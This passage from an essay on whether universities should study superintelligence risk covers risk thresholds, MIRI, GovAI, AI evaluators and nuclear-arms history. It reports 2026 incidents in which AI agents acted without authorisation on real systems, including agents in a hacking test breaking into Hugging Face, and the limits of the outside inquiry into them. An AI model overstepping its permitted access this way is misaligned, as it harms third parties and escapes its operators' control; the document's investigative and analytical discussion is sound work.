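The comparison with aviation is problematic because a flight is one of millions, and nobody has said what the equivalent unit is for AI. A standard that seems extremely strict for one model could be far too lax for the whole industry. If companies trained 1,000 advanced models a year, each with a risk of one in 10 million, the yearly risk would be one in 10,000, and over a century it would reach about one in 100.

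Price's figure also does not follow from his own principle. If a serious air accident kills 150 people and happens once in 10 million flights, the expected number of deaths per flight is 0.000015. For a disaster that would kill eight billion people to have an expected death toll no higher than that, its probability would have to be below about one in 500 trillion. Nobody can establish a probability that small for a new technology, because a mistake in the reasoning would always be far more likely.

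People accept the risk of flying because they want to get somewhere. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a 2000 physics paper about the safety of a particle collider, starts from the same principle, that no risk is worth taking without some benefit. It argues that physicists should accept much stricter limits on the chance of a global catastrophe, even if this delays or prevents some interesting experiments. Superintelligence is harder to judge because its supporters expect it to cure diseases, and I. J. Good once thought that human survival depended on it. A limit of one in 10 million might be too strict if they are right and far too generous if the benefits are trivial.

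These problems affect anyone deciding whether to build a machine. Universities mostly have to decide whether to study one, which costs much less and endangers hardly anyone. For that decision, the exact threshold matters little as long as the risk is well above it.

But Price's principle doesn't settle how much to study the danger. Suppose one danger has a probability of one in 100,000, and £1 million of research would halve it. With eight billion lives at stake, that research would save 40,000 lives on average, at £25 each. Another danger has a probability of one in ten, but no research anyone can think of would change it. Spending £1 million on that one would save nobody unless it led to a better idea. The *Challenger* engineers knew which part would fail and that the remedy was to wait for warmer weather. Researchers on superintelligence haven't identified an equivalent part, so the principle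 gives clearer support to a modest programme to look for one than to a large programme.

The principle, like the expected-value argument for the first centres, needs a way to screen out arbitrary catastrophes. In the philosophical puzzle "Pascal's mugging", an unarmed stranger demands your wallet, promising an astronomical reward or threatening an astronomical disaster. However small the chance that the stranger is telling the truth, a large enough reward or disaster makes it seem rational to pay.

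Price concedes that this is a reasonable objection to his principle. He answers that people should rely on experts, and that the objection hardly applies to AI because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". His source for those probabilities is a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement's members. His reply to the first criticism therefore depends on the judgement of people whose independence critics such as Ahmed and Torres question. Price advises readers to disregard attacks on the character of those who give warnings unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice, but doubts about independence do bear on it.

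His case doesn't have to depend on the survey. A better filter would test whether the story has a mechanism whose steps outsiders can examine, and whether any finding could make its supporters less worried. Pascal's mugger fails both tests, and the mugger's story is no more plausible than its opposite, in which paying causes the disaster. The argument about superintelligence does have a mechanism, and people outside the movement can dispute each part of it, as Narayanan and Kapoor do with the part about speed. It would be fairer to ask its supporters whether any finding would make them less worried.

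### What has happened since 2023

In 2026 AI companies disclosed that some of their agents, programs that carry out long tasks by operating other software, had done things they weren't authorised to do on real computer systems, including other organisations' systems. This weakens the claim that the concern is purely hypothetical. Losing control partly means that a machine does something its operators didn't permit and they find out afterwards. Researchers can now examine actual cases of this, repeat them under different conditions and test remedies.

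It also weakens a reassurance that Edwards gave the Washington Post. Asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, he said there were "too many humans in the loop" and would be for 20 or 30 years. The incidents were far smaller than such a takeover, but he was relying on people being involved at every important point, and within three years agents were taking steps that no person had approved.

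The incidents provide much less evidence about superintelligence. People could still stop these agents, so they had not fully lost control. A badly isolated test or a careless instruction can lead an agent to overstep its limits even if it has no aim of resisting people. The warning about ape language applies here too, because observers can easily read motives into a record of what an agent did. The cases also do not show how quickly machines could improve themselves, or whether better safeguards will arrive first. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that a normal technology develops this way, with faults appearing at a limited scale and engineers then trying to fix them. Someone who agrees with Bostrom would answer that engineers can make such fixes only while the machines are too weak to prevent them.

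Counts of research papers give little support to the claim about displaced attention. At the twelve conferences they studied, Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers with only safety keywords and 2,959 with only ethics keywords. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which classified papers differently, found 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics for the same years, 2020 to 2025. It also found that catastrophic risks were "almost absent" from peer-reviewed safety research, so superintelligence can hardly have displaced other subjects there. But the critics complain mainly about journalists, politicians and donors, whom these studies don't cover. The near absence of catastrophic risks also helps the critics' case, because it means that few of the arguments behind the public warnings have been peer reviewed.

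The companies' conduct is hard to explain as marketing. A warning about a future superintelligence may make a company look good, but admitting that its current agents entered other people's systems invites lawsuits and inspections, and OpenAI gave up a product when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. However, the companies still choose most of what outsiders learn about such incidents, so an academic who relies on their reports is relying on that selection.

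Academic scrutiny has become easier to obtain. Edwards said in 2023 that a new postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment in Stanford's computer science department as "a regular Stanford class", rather than one run by students or outside experts. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to regard the field as suspiciously as they might someone recruiting for a religion. She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students. The field's popularity puts more people who never belonged to the movement in a position to find its mistakes, though it does not prove the work is good.

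## The case for doing the work outside universities

Academics can scrutinise real AI systems only if they can afford to run them and have permission to examine their inner workings. People who would leave the study of superintelligence to non-profit bodies, companies or governments doubt that universities will get the money or the permission. They also think academic work is too slow for a subject that changes every few months.

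### Computers, speed and permission

The gap in computing power opened quickly. According to Transformer, less than a decade ago a researcher could train a language model with a handful of graphics processors, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 of them, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing and a dedicated team of engineers. The $17.7 million that its main funder has given Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI since 2016 would cover less than a tenth of the computing for one such model. Universities also struggle to compete for people. The average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth as much as OpenAI's median technical employee, although that compares trainees with experienced staff.

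Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers a very long time in AI. A test of one company's model can be out of date by the time it is published, because the company may have replaced the model. The delay matters less for I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines, which is as easy to assess now as it was in 1965.

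A rich university could buy more computing time, but the best models are closed, so it would still need the developer's permission to study their inner workings or training data. David Krueger, who co-wrote the research agenda on human extinction with Andrew Critch, said many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. But access also varies within companies, and some employees told Transformer they had little more than academics did.

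The case for leaving universities is strongest for experiments on the newest systems. It is much weaker for theoretical work such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which none of these obstacles would have prevented.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked outside universities for longer than anyone else in the field. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its founding, as the Singularity Institute, to 27 July 2000. By MIRI's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it to speed up the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Its first official mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2003 Yudkowsky had realised that making such a machine friendly was a serious problem in itself, and the institute shifted most of its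 research to that problem. MIRI dates its present name to 2013, a year later than Burden and colleagues do.

Yudkowsky's online essays about reasoning and AI led to LessWrong, the forum where many safety researchers still discuss their work. But MIRI was never entirely separate from universities. Sandberg recalls that LessWrong also grew out of a group blog started by the Oxford institute, and that Yudkowsky spoke at Oxford's 2008 conference on global catastrophes.

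From 2013 to 2018 MIRI worked mainly on the mathematical foundations of alignment. Its researchers had no teaching, few administrative duties and little pressure to publish, and they deliberately chose problems they expected universities and companies to neglect. They had the freedom that Bostrom wanted for his staff, without a host faculty. The results disappointed them, and by 2020 MIRI's leaders doubted that their research, or anyone else's, would succeed in time. MIRI now states that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

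A university might have done no better, since the problem may be too hard. But MIRI's experience is evidence that freedom from academic duties is not enough to solve it. MIRI may also have received less outside scrutiny because of that freedom.

That freedom made it easier for MIRI to change course. It now campaigns for a halt to AI development until someone solves alignment. MIRI (2025) projected spending of about $8 million in 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, much of it on how governments could enforce a halt. Its staff have drafted an international agreement, and its chief executive has testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. Individual professors can campaign for a halt, but a university would find it very hard to adopt one as its official aim. But people who doubt MIRI's conclusion have little reason to treat it as a neutral source.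 MIRI still seeks academic readers, and its *Announcing* (2026) mentions six new papers from its governance researchers for an international conference.

Like the university centres, MIRI depends on a few donors. It sought $6 million in its appeal at the end of 2025 and raised just over $1.8 million, plus matching funds. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) counts 350 donors to that appeal. Early in 2026, one further donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Those two gifts totalled about seven times what the appeal had raised before matching.

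### Why Oxford's governance programme left

AI governance is the study and design of the rules, institutions and agreements under which people build and use AI. The best-known university group in the field, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, although the field seems suited to a university because it needs lawyers and political scientists more than computers. GovAI traces its origins to a research group at Yale and to the programme that Allan Dafoe set up at Oxford in 2017. It became the largest team in the Future of Humanity Institute before it left.

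There are two accounts of why the centre left Oxford. The announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, explained that Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, but Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and the centre's status at the university depended on his position there. The staff also expected much lower administrative costs outside Oxford, and most of the people in their network already worked elsewhere. Three years later, Sandberg wrote that the team left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the Philosophy Faculty's administration had imposed.

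The accounts are compatible. Dafoe's new job explains the timing. The restrictions, which by then included a hiring freeze, may explain why the others did not try to stay under another director. GovAI also had a reason to be tactful in 2021 because several of the Oxford researchers it hoped to involve still needed the university's approval.

Garfinkel, the new organisation's acting director at the time, reported that it had raised $3.8 million during the move and now had more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and starting programmes. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the research team grew from 11 to 17 that year. Another 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships in London and Washington, and former participants went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute. GovAI's researchers proposed ways for outsiders to check whether companies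 keep their safety commitments. They also asked specialists to forecast biological risks from AI, and found that language models had already passed thresholds that the specialists did not expect until after 2030.

A group under a hiring freeze could not have expanded like this, although governments and donors also became much more interested in AI over the same years. Oxford deserves some credit too, because when the group began, the most impressive AI systems were, in Garfinkel's words, "more or less toys", and few organisations would have paid people to think about governing them. Sandberg says the Oxford institute usually worked this way, supporting a neglected subject until it could continue elsewhere.

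Leaving Oxford created a conflict of interest, because Dafoe planned to help lead GovAI while working for DeepMind. DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, and GovAI studies how governments should regulate such companies. A reader of the announcement asked how GovAI's research could remain unaffected. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the decision, and that it wanted a board on which none of industry, government or academia had a majority. Oxford's refusal to allow two posts would have avoided the conflict, whatever the reason for the refusal. GovAI's website later stated that it did not accept money from private companies. However, it has other large donors to consider. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) lists $2.8 million recommended by Open Philanthropy.

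### Evaluators and government institutes

Non-profit evaluators test what AI systems can do and how they behave. METR, one of the best known, tests frontier models, sometimes with access that developers don't give the public. An evaluator can employ a permanent team of engineers, send them to a company at short notice, and agree to share some findings only with that company. A doctoral student who spent a year on a confidential report couldn't show that work to an appointment panel.

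Evaluators are fairly close to the companies they assess. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies, and that METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations linked to effective altruism. These backgrounds give evaluators skills and contacts that few academics have, but also make it more likely that the people who build, fund and test a system will share the same blind spots.

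Unlike a non-profit or a university, a government institute can employ people with security clearance to test a model against classified knowledge about weapons. A company may also be more willing to show an unreleased model to officials than to academics, and if it refuses, the government can pass a law requiring access.

A government institute has to follow its government's priorities. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June 2025 the American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both changes show how quickly a government can alter an institute's purpose, although a new name need not stop anyone's research. Civil servants also usually need permission to publish awkward results.

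### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, then got unusual access to investigate why. They wrote one joint report, which was published alongside OpenAI's own findings on 26 August. It also appears on Redwood's site as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Redwood Research, 2026). *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) mistakenly refers to reports by two independent research firms.

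The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked for METR on contract. Nobody from a university took part. The investigators agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, started work at its offices that evening and published four weeks later, far sooner than the fastest conference would have allowed.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set. In six days at OpenAI, they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, mostly to have AI agents read transcripts that were often millions of words or word fragments long. The credits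 they used were worth more than a third of what the Berkeley centre's founding grant provided per year.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access that METR says investigators would need for a thorough inquiry. The table compares this with the access METR had in August.

| What a thorough investigation needs | What METR had |
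|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, but not of the internal model that accounted for about 95% |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small amount of activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was outside the agreed scope |

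The investigators had to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty excerpts from the agents' private reasoning in that report, while METR's confidential report to OpenAI had more than a hundred. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions.

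The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. METR saw no clear case of lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

METR admits in a footnote that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its main conclusions and deserves credit for the disclosure. Any evaluator that relies on voluntary access faces the same pressure on its independence. A tenured professor would depend less than METR on being invited back, but a company would have been much less likely to invite one in the first place.

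### Institutes inside the companies

Companies have also founded their own institutes for this research. Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 to study AI's effects on society and inform policy on the risks of more advanced systems, including how people should monitor and regulate machines that improve themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society* reports that engineers, economists and social scientists from the company will staff it. Anthropic says the institute has information available only to those who build frontier systems and will "report candidly" on what it learns.

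Access is the best argument for such an institute, because its staff could discover that a new model resists correction long before any outsider could test it. The promise of candour is harder to rely on. Anthropic pays the researchers and controls the information, so it could stop a paper or close the institute, and outsiders might never learn what they had missed. To be independent, the institute would need staff the company could not easily dismiss, money it could not withdraw at will, and the right to publish without its approval. The announcement, as Help Net Security describes it, offered none of these. Anthropic was also suing the American government at the time for designating it a supply chain risk, so it had its own interests in how governments treat AI companies.

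Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, launched the DeepMind Institute in September 2026. CNA, citing the Financial Times, reports that it aims to broaden public discussion of artificial general intelligence, and that its first three essays deal with AI safety, economic policy and a "new utopianism". The institute is not independent, because it belongs to a company trying to build general intelligence. This does less damage to essays, whose reasoning readers can judge, than it would to secret test results, but it may still affect which answers the institute considers. Legg warned that AI must not outpace safety controls, but his institute is unlikely to conclude, as MIRI has, that everyone should stop trying to build general intelligence.

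Accounts from two former OpenAI employees suggest how company control can affect research. One told Transformer, anonymously, about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for anything unflattering. The employee said that most of their comments concerned appearances and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. The other, Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, had felt fairly well protected from commercial pressure but thought that would be harder now. The new institutes would face similar pressures if their parent companies treated them like other departments, though neither account is about them.

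### What universities offer in return

Tenure is the clearest advantage universities have. A professor with a permanent post can publish a result that embarrasses a company or a minister without losing their job. That helps Berkeley's professors more than the researchers on short contracts at the dedicated centres. Tenure also lets people persist with a subject after it goes out of fashion. Google DeepMind has cut back some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal parts, but a tenured professor who still believed in it could continue.

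Universities also train people for longer. Short programmes outside universities have become very popular, and applications to one of them, MATS, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. But specialists in language processing complained to Transformer that eager newcomers to interpretability often reinvent existing methods because they ignore mainstream academic work. A doctorate gives students several years to learn what others have already tried, but that will seem too long to anyone who expects superintelligence within two years.

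*The role of academia in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that universities are slow, bureaucratic and poor at peer review. It argues for using them anyway because academia is how the world tells "knowledge from quackery". Price's case for a centre at Cambridge rested on the same idea. This argument is more persuasive when the academics have examined the evidence themselves, so the problem of access applies here too.

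Academics already have some ways round the lack of access. They can study open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that determine how the model behaves, without asking permission. This suits research on how models work in general, but they can't use it to find out what a company's unreleased system did recently. An evaluator could also hire academics for a particular investigation, as METR hired Greenblatt. The academics would then see what the evaluator's own staff see, subject to the same redactions, and their university would have to accept that they might not be able to publish everything they found.

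A more ambitious arrangement would take the choice away from the companies. A reader commenting on a forum copy of the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI's terms and asked for the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, along with full editorial independence. The reader suggested that if companies would not agree, legislators should consider forcing them to accept investigations of serious incidents. Such a law could let academics join the investigating team without having to please the company to be invited back.

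## What universities did about nuclear weapons, and how far it carries over

Universities helped to make the atomic bomb during the Second World War, but some of them began to treat its control as an academic subject only around 1960. With superintelligence, they opened centres to study the danger before anyone knew how to build it. The first academics to worry about nuclear weapons knew the technology well because they were building it, but wartime secrecy kept them from discussing it in public. Academics today can speak freely about the most capable AI systems but can seldom examine them.

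The bomb project relied heavily on universities. *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021) traces the project's first organised computing to Berkeley in the spring of 1942, where Ernest Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory was working on ways to separate the kind of uranium needed for bombs. At the University of Chicago, the Metallurgical Laboratory, whose name was a cover, worked on reactors for making plutonium.

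Silence among academics gained a little time in the case of nuclear weapons, but one group's refusal to join was enough to end it. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard hoped to keep the idea of a bomb from Nazi Germany. In London in 1933 he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits sets off others. In 1936, according to *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (2015), he proposed "a conspiracy of those scientists who work in this field", and he tried to persuade colleagues not to publish. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts how this failed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to join and published its results in March and April 1939. A week after the second article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission. Enrico Fermi did keep his graphite measurements to himself. This probably left the Germans dependent on heavy water,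 which the Allies could sabotage.

### The Franck Report and the *Bulletin*

On 2 June 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton told the Chicago laboratory's staff what a government body called the Interim Committee had concluded about the bomb. Nine days later, seven of the scientists finished a secret report on the bomb's political consequences. James Franck chaired the group, which included Szilard, and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the text.

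*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could protect itself only through an international agreement or, failing that, by scattering its cities and industries so widely that no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking. Secrecy would fail within a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic facts. The Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land, so it would almost certainly find its own uranium. A bigger stockpile would not stop an enemy who struck first.

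An agreement on international control would require trust. The committee argued that if America dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would be unlikely to believe its promises to give up such weapons. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. America might still use the bomb against Japan later, if the United Nations and the American public approved. If an agreement was out of reach, the committee still opposed a surprise attack and thought it better to delay even the demonstration, since an arms race would start immediately afterwards and America would do better with a longer lead.

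The report also proposed two practical ways to control uranium. An international board could ration the ore so tightly that no country could make a bomb, or it could allow unlimited mining and track every pound. Franck and colleagues insisted that "no paper agreement can be sufficient" without inspections. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The forecast was good, although the committee did not foresee how spies would help the Soviets.

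The Franck Report failed partly because it came too late. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the Interim Committee decided on 1 June to use the bomb without warning, before the Chicago group had met. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, and the committee confirmed its decision on 21 June (Wikipedia, *Franck Report*).

The government also listened to other scientists, whom it had appointed itself. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a four-man Scientific Panel as the connection between the scientists and the policymakers. Its members were Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), they recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before it was used, but also recognised an obligation to use it to save American lives. According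 to Ord, they considered several kinds of harmless demonstration and reluctantly concluded that none would work.

The Chicago proposal had a weakness. Franck and colleagues doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will even if they hit a city, and an explosion in a desert would presumably have impressed Japan even less. The committee cared more about the arms race than about ending the war quickly, but the people making the decision did not. In July Szilard tried again with a petition to President Truman, which 69 others also signed. Ord reports that it never reached Truman.

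Officials censored the Franck Report before releasing it in 1946. *The Uncensored Franck Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) goes back to the original text, which described the bomb as a "million" times more destructive than a German rocket. A censor had changed "million" to "thousand".

By then the scientists had turned to the public. According to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the Chicago physicist John Simpson called a meeting the day after the bombing of Hiroshima to discuss how to inform people. This led to the founding of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago in September, and the group started its newsletter, the *Bulletin*, in December. It also held conferences and lobbied, according to the University of Chicago Library's *Guide to the atomic scientists of Chicago records 1943-1955* (2007). Scientists had more success in public than they had in secret, as their lobbying helped to put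 American atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946.

Rabinowitch edited the *Bulletin* until his death in 1973. In a passage quoted by Mecklin (2018), he recalled that its founders expected the bomb to be "only the first of many dangerous presents from Pandora's box of modern science", an image they used long before Price did. In 2016 the *Bulletin*'s director, Rachel Bronson, said that driverless cars were interesting but that it would probably not publish on them. It was more concerned with computers that recode themselves and perhaps remove "humans from the narrative". The *Bulletin* is Chicago's best-known response to the bomb, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Rachel Bronson's Interview* explains that it is a separate non-profit with offices at the University of Chicago, which gives it freedom to act.

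### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In July 1942 a group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss the theory of the bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. That summer Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything before it on earth. He wondered whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to heat the air around them, until the whole atmosphere burned. This may be the earliest technical study of how a new technology could cause human extinction.

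Konopinski, Teller and a colleague wrote up the argument in 1946. Burning can spread through the air only if fusion adds energy to a patch of hot air faster than the patch loses energy as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that two nuclei react every time they touch, that each reaction releases as much energy as the most energetic of the likely reactions, and that all this energy stays where it is produced.

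Even then, *L* was greater than *G* at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at about 100 billion degrees, where *L* was about 1.6 times *G*. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have to split some 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium completely. The Franck committee expected a bomb of the mid-1950s to contain about 20 kg and to split 6 per cent of it, or 1.2 kg, less than a millionth of the amount needed. A hydrogen bomb might put more of its energy into the air, but in a large enough fireball the radiation would carry extra energy away from the hot electrons and widen the margin again.

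The physicists conceded that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they wanted more work on the question because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. A later physics paper, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that they gave no probability of disaster. Yet Compton reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the project if the risk had been above three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. His limit was thirty times the one Price later proposed for AI. When asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. People still repeat it, although the physicists' actual argument was better than any number they could have drawn from it.

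Ord is more worried about who did the checking. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and the physicists wanted the project to succeed. Ord also points to Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers predicted 5 megatons and got three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. He would want the chance of a major mistake in the ignition calculation to be below 1 per cent, and he isn't sure that it was. The comparison is a little unfair, since the bomb's designers were trying to predict a yield, while the ignition calculation exaggerated every danger the physicists could think of. But exaggerating known dangers doesn't protect against one that nobody has thought of, which is what went wrong in 1954. In 1979 two scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, studied the problem again and found that neither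 the air nor the oceans could ignite. Igniting the oceans would have required twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

Good's argument about an intelligence explosion raises a similar question about whether each round yields enough to sustain the next. The physicists could answer theirs because they knew what air is made of and how hot gas loses energy. Nobody has an equivalent limit on how much one improvement to a machine helps with the next, so researchers can't be sure they are overestimating the danger.

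### Arms control as an academic subject

In 1960 a group from Harvard and MIT, including the economist Thomas Schelling, the chemist Paul Doty and the engineer Jerome Wiesner, began to meet regularly to discuss arms control. The Twentieth Century Fund, a private foundation, paid for a summer study that year. Schelling and others distinguished arms control from disarmament. They cared less about how many weapons each side had than about whether either side could gain by attacking first.

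Suppose each side has 100 missiles, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one missile on the ground. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 and has none left, while the victim still has 50. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 with only 20 missiles. Each side has the same number of missiles in both cases, but only the second case gives them a reason to strike first. A treaty that limits the number of warheads per missile can therefore make war less likely without reducing the number of missiles.

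These ideas reached the government quickly because the people behind them also advised it. Wiesner became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, as Schelling had recommended. Doty founded a permanent programme at Harvard in 1973 with money from the Ford Foundation, and it is now the Belfer Center.

Princeton's programme on science and global security dates from the mid-1970s and got most of its money from foundations. Its founders, who included the physicists Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel, argued that extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel would make it easier for countries to build bombs, and President Carter stopped American plans to do this commercially in 1977. Von Hippel later worked with Soviet scientists on ways to detect warheads, and in 1989 they tested radiation detectors on a Soviet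 cruiser carrying a nuclear missile.

Stanford's arms-control centre opened in 1983 under the political scientist John Lewis and the physicist Sidney Drell, again with foundation money. William Perry worked there before he became secretary of defense. In 1991 Perry and Harvard's Ashton Carter, with support from the Carnegie Corporation, helped develop the case for paying to secure the collapsing Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Congress passed a law that year to fund this work.

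This record is impressive, but it is hard to say how much credit the centres deserve for it. Wiesner and Drell already advised the government, and officials might have listened to them anyway. The field was also small. Kennette Benedict told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025) that Ruth Adams, a former *Bulletin* editor, hired her in 1987 at the MacArthur Foundation, where they funded scientists at universities and international conferences. Rabinowitch's son became a vice president of the foundation, and Benedict later ran the *Bulletin*. Critics of AI safety complain of a similar circle of funders and researchers. In the nuclear field, such a circle did not prevent useful work, though it may have kept some critics out.

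### Pugwash

The main international effort was the Pugwash Conferences, named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in July 1957. Cyrus Eaton, a businessman born there, paid for the meeting. The leading organiser was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the bomb project when he learned that Germany was not close to building one. Rabinowitch also served on the committee that kept the meetings going, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

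Participants attended Pugwash meetings as individuals, and the organisers kept the discussions private so that people could try out ideas their governments had not approved. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic instruments to detect underground nuclear tests, which might have reduced the need for foreign inspectors. The two governments did not agree on how to monitor such tests, and the 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. Pugwash scientists also argued in the 1960s that missile defences would encourage both sides to build more missiles. The superpowers limited such defences in 1972.

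Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend the Pugwash conferences, so they were less independent than they appeared, but what they heard was also likely to reach Moscow. Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, which recognised their effort but doesn't show how much it changed. Its success depended on physicists on both sides who could check each other's technical claims and then report to someone in power.

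### A university that ran weapons laboratories

The University of California managed Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first nuclear bombs, from 1943 to 2006, and Livermore from 1952 to 2007. It has since managed both laboratories with partners. Supporters of the university's role said it would protect the scientists' freedom to give honest advice, while critics said it lent respectability to an arms race.

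In 1978 the directors of the two laboratories urged President Carter not to ban all nuclear tests, arguing that they needed tests to keep the weapons reliable. They may have been sincere, but a ban would also have ended much of their work. In 1983 the university, while still designing nuclear weapons, opened an institute to study global conflict and how to avoid a nuclear war. The institute's first director, Herbert York, had been the first director of Livermore and later a negotiator for a test ban. York's career shows that someone who has built weapons can argue for limiting them, but no individual can remove the laboratories' conflict of interest. In 1990 most of the professors who voted wanted to give up the laboratories, but the university's governing board renewed the contracts.

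A university that helped a company build frontier models and also assessed their risks would face much the same conflict. It would have better access to the models than most academics, but also more to lose from an unwelcome finding.

### Four differences from superintelligence

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them stress that after Hiroshima nobody had to be persuaded that the bomb was dangerous, whereas experts still disagree about the danger of AI. This difference is a serious reason to doubt that a Pugwash for superintelligence would succeed quickly. It matters less for the first research, because the ignition study and the Franck Report both came before anyone had exploded a bomb. Ord recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, about a day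 before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This shows that an eminent expert can be wrong to dismiss an idea, but judging how often that happens would also require counting the ideas that experts rightly dismissed.

Ownership has changed too. The American government paid for the bomb and controlled it from the start. By Ord's estimate, the bomb project employed about one in every thousand Americans at its peak. Companies own the leading AI systems and compete to sell them, so academics who want limits have to influence several companies as well as governments. AI also has many peaceful uses, while *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* describes the bomb as "purely a device of death". A country loses much less by giving up such a weapon than by giving up AI, which its hospitals and businesses want.

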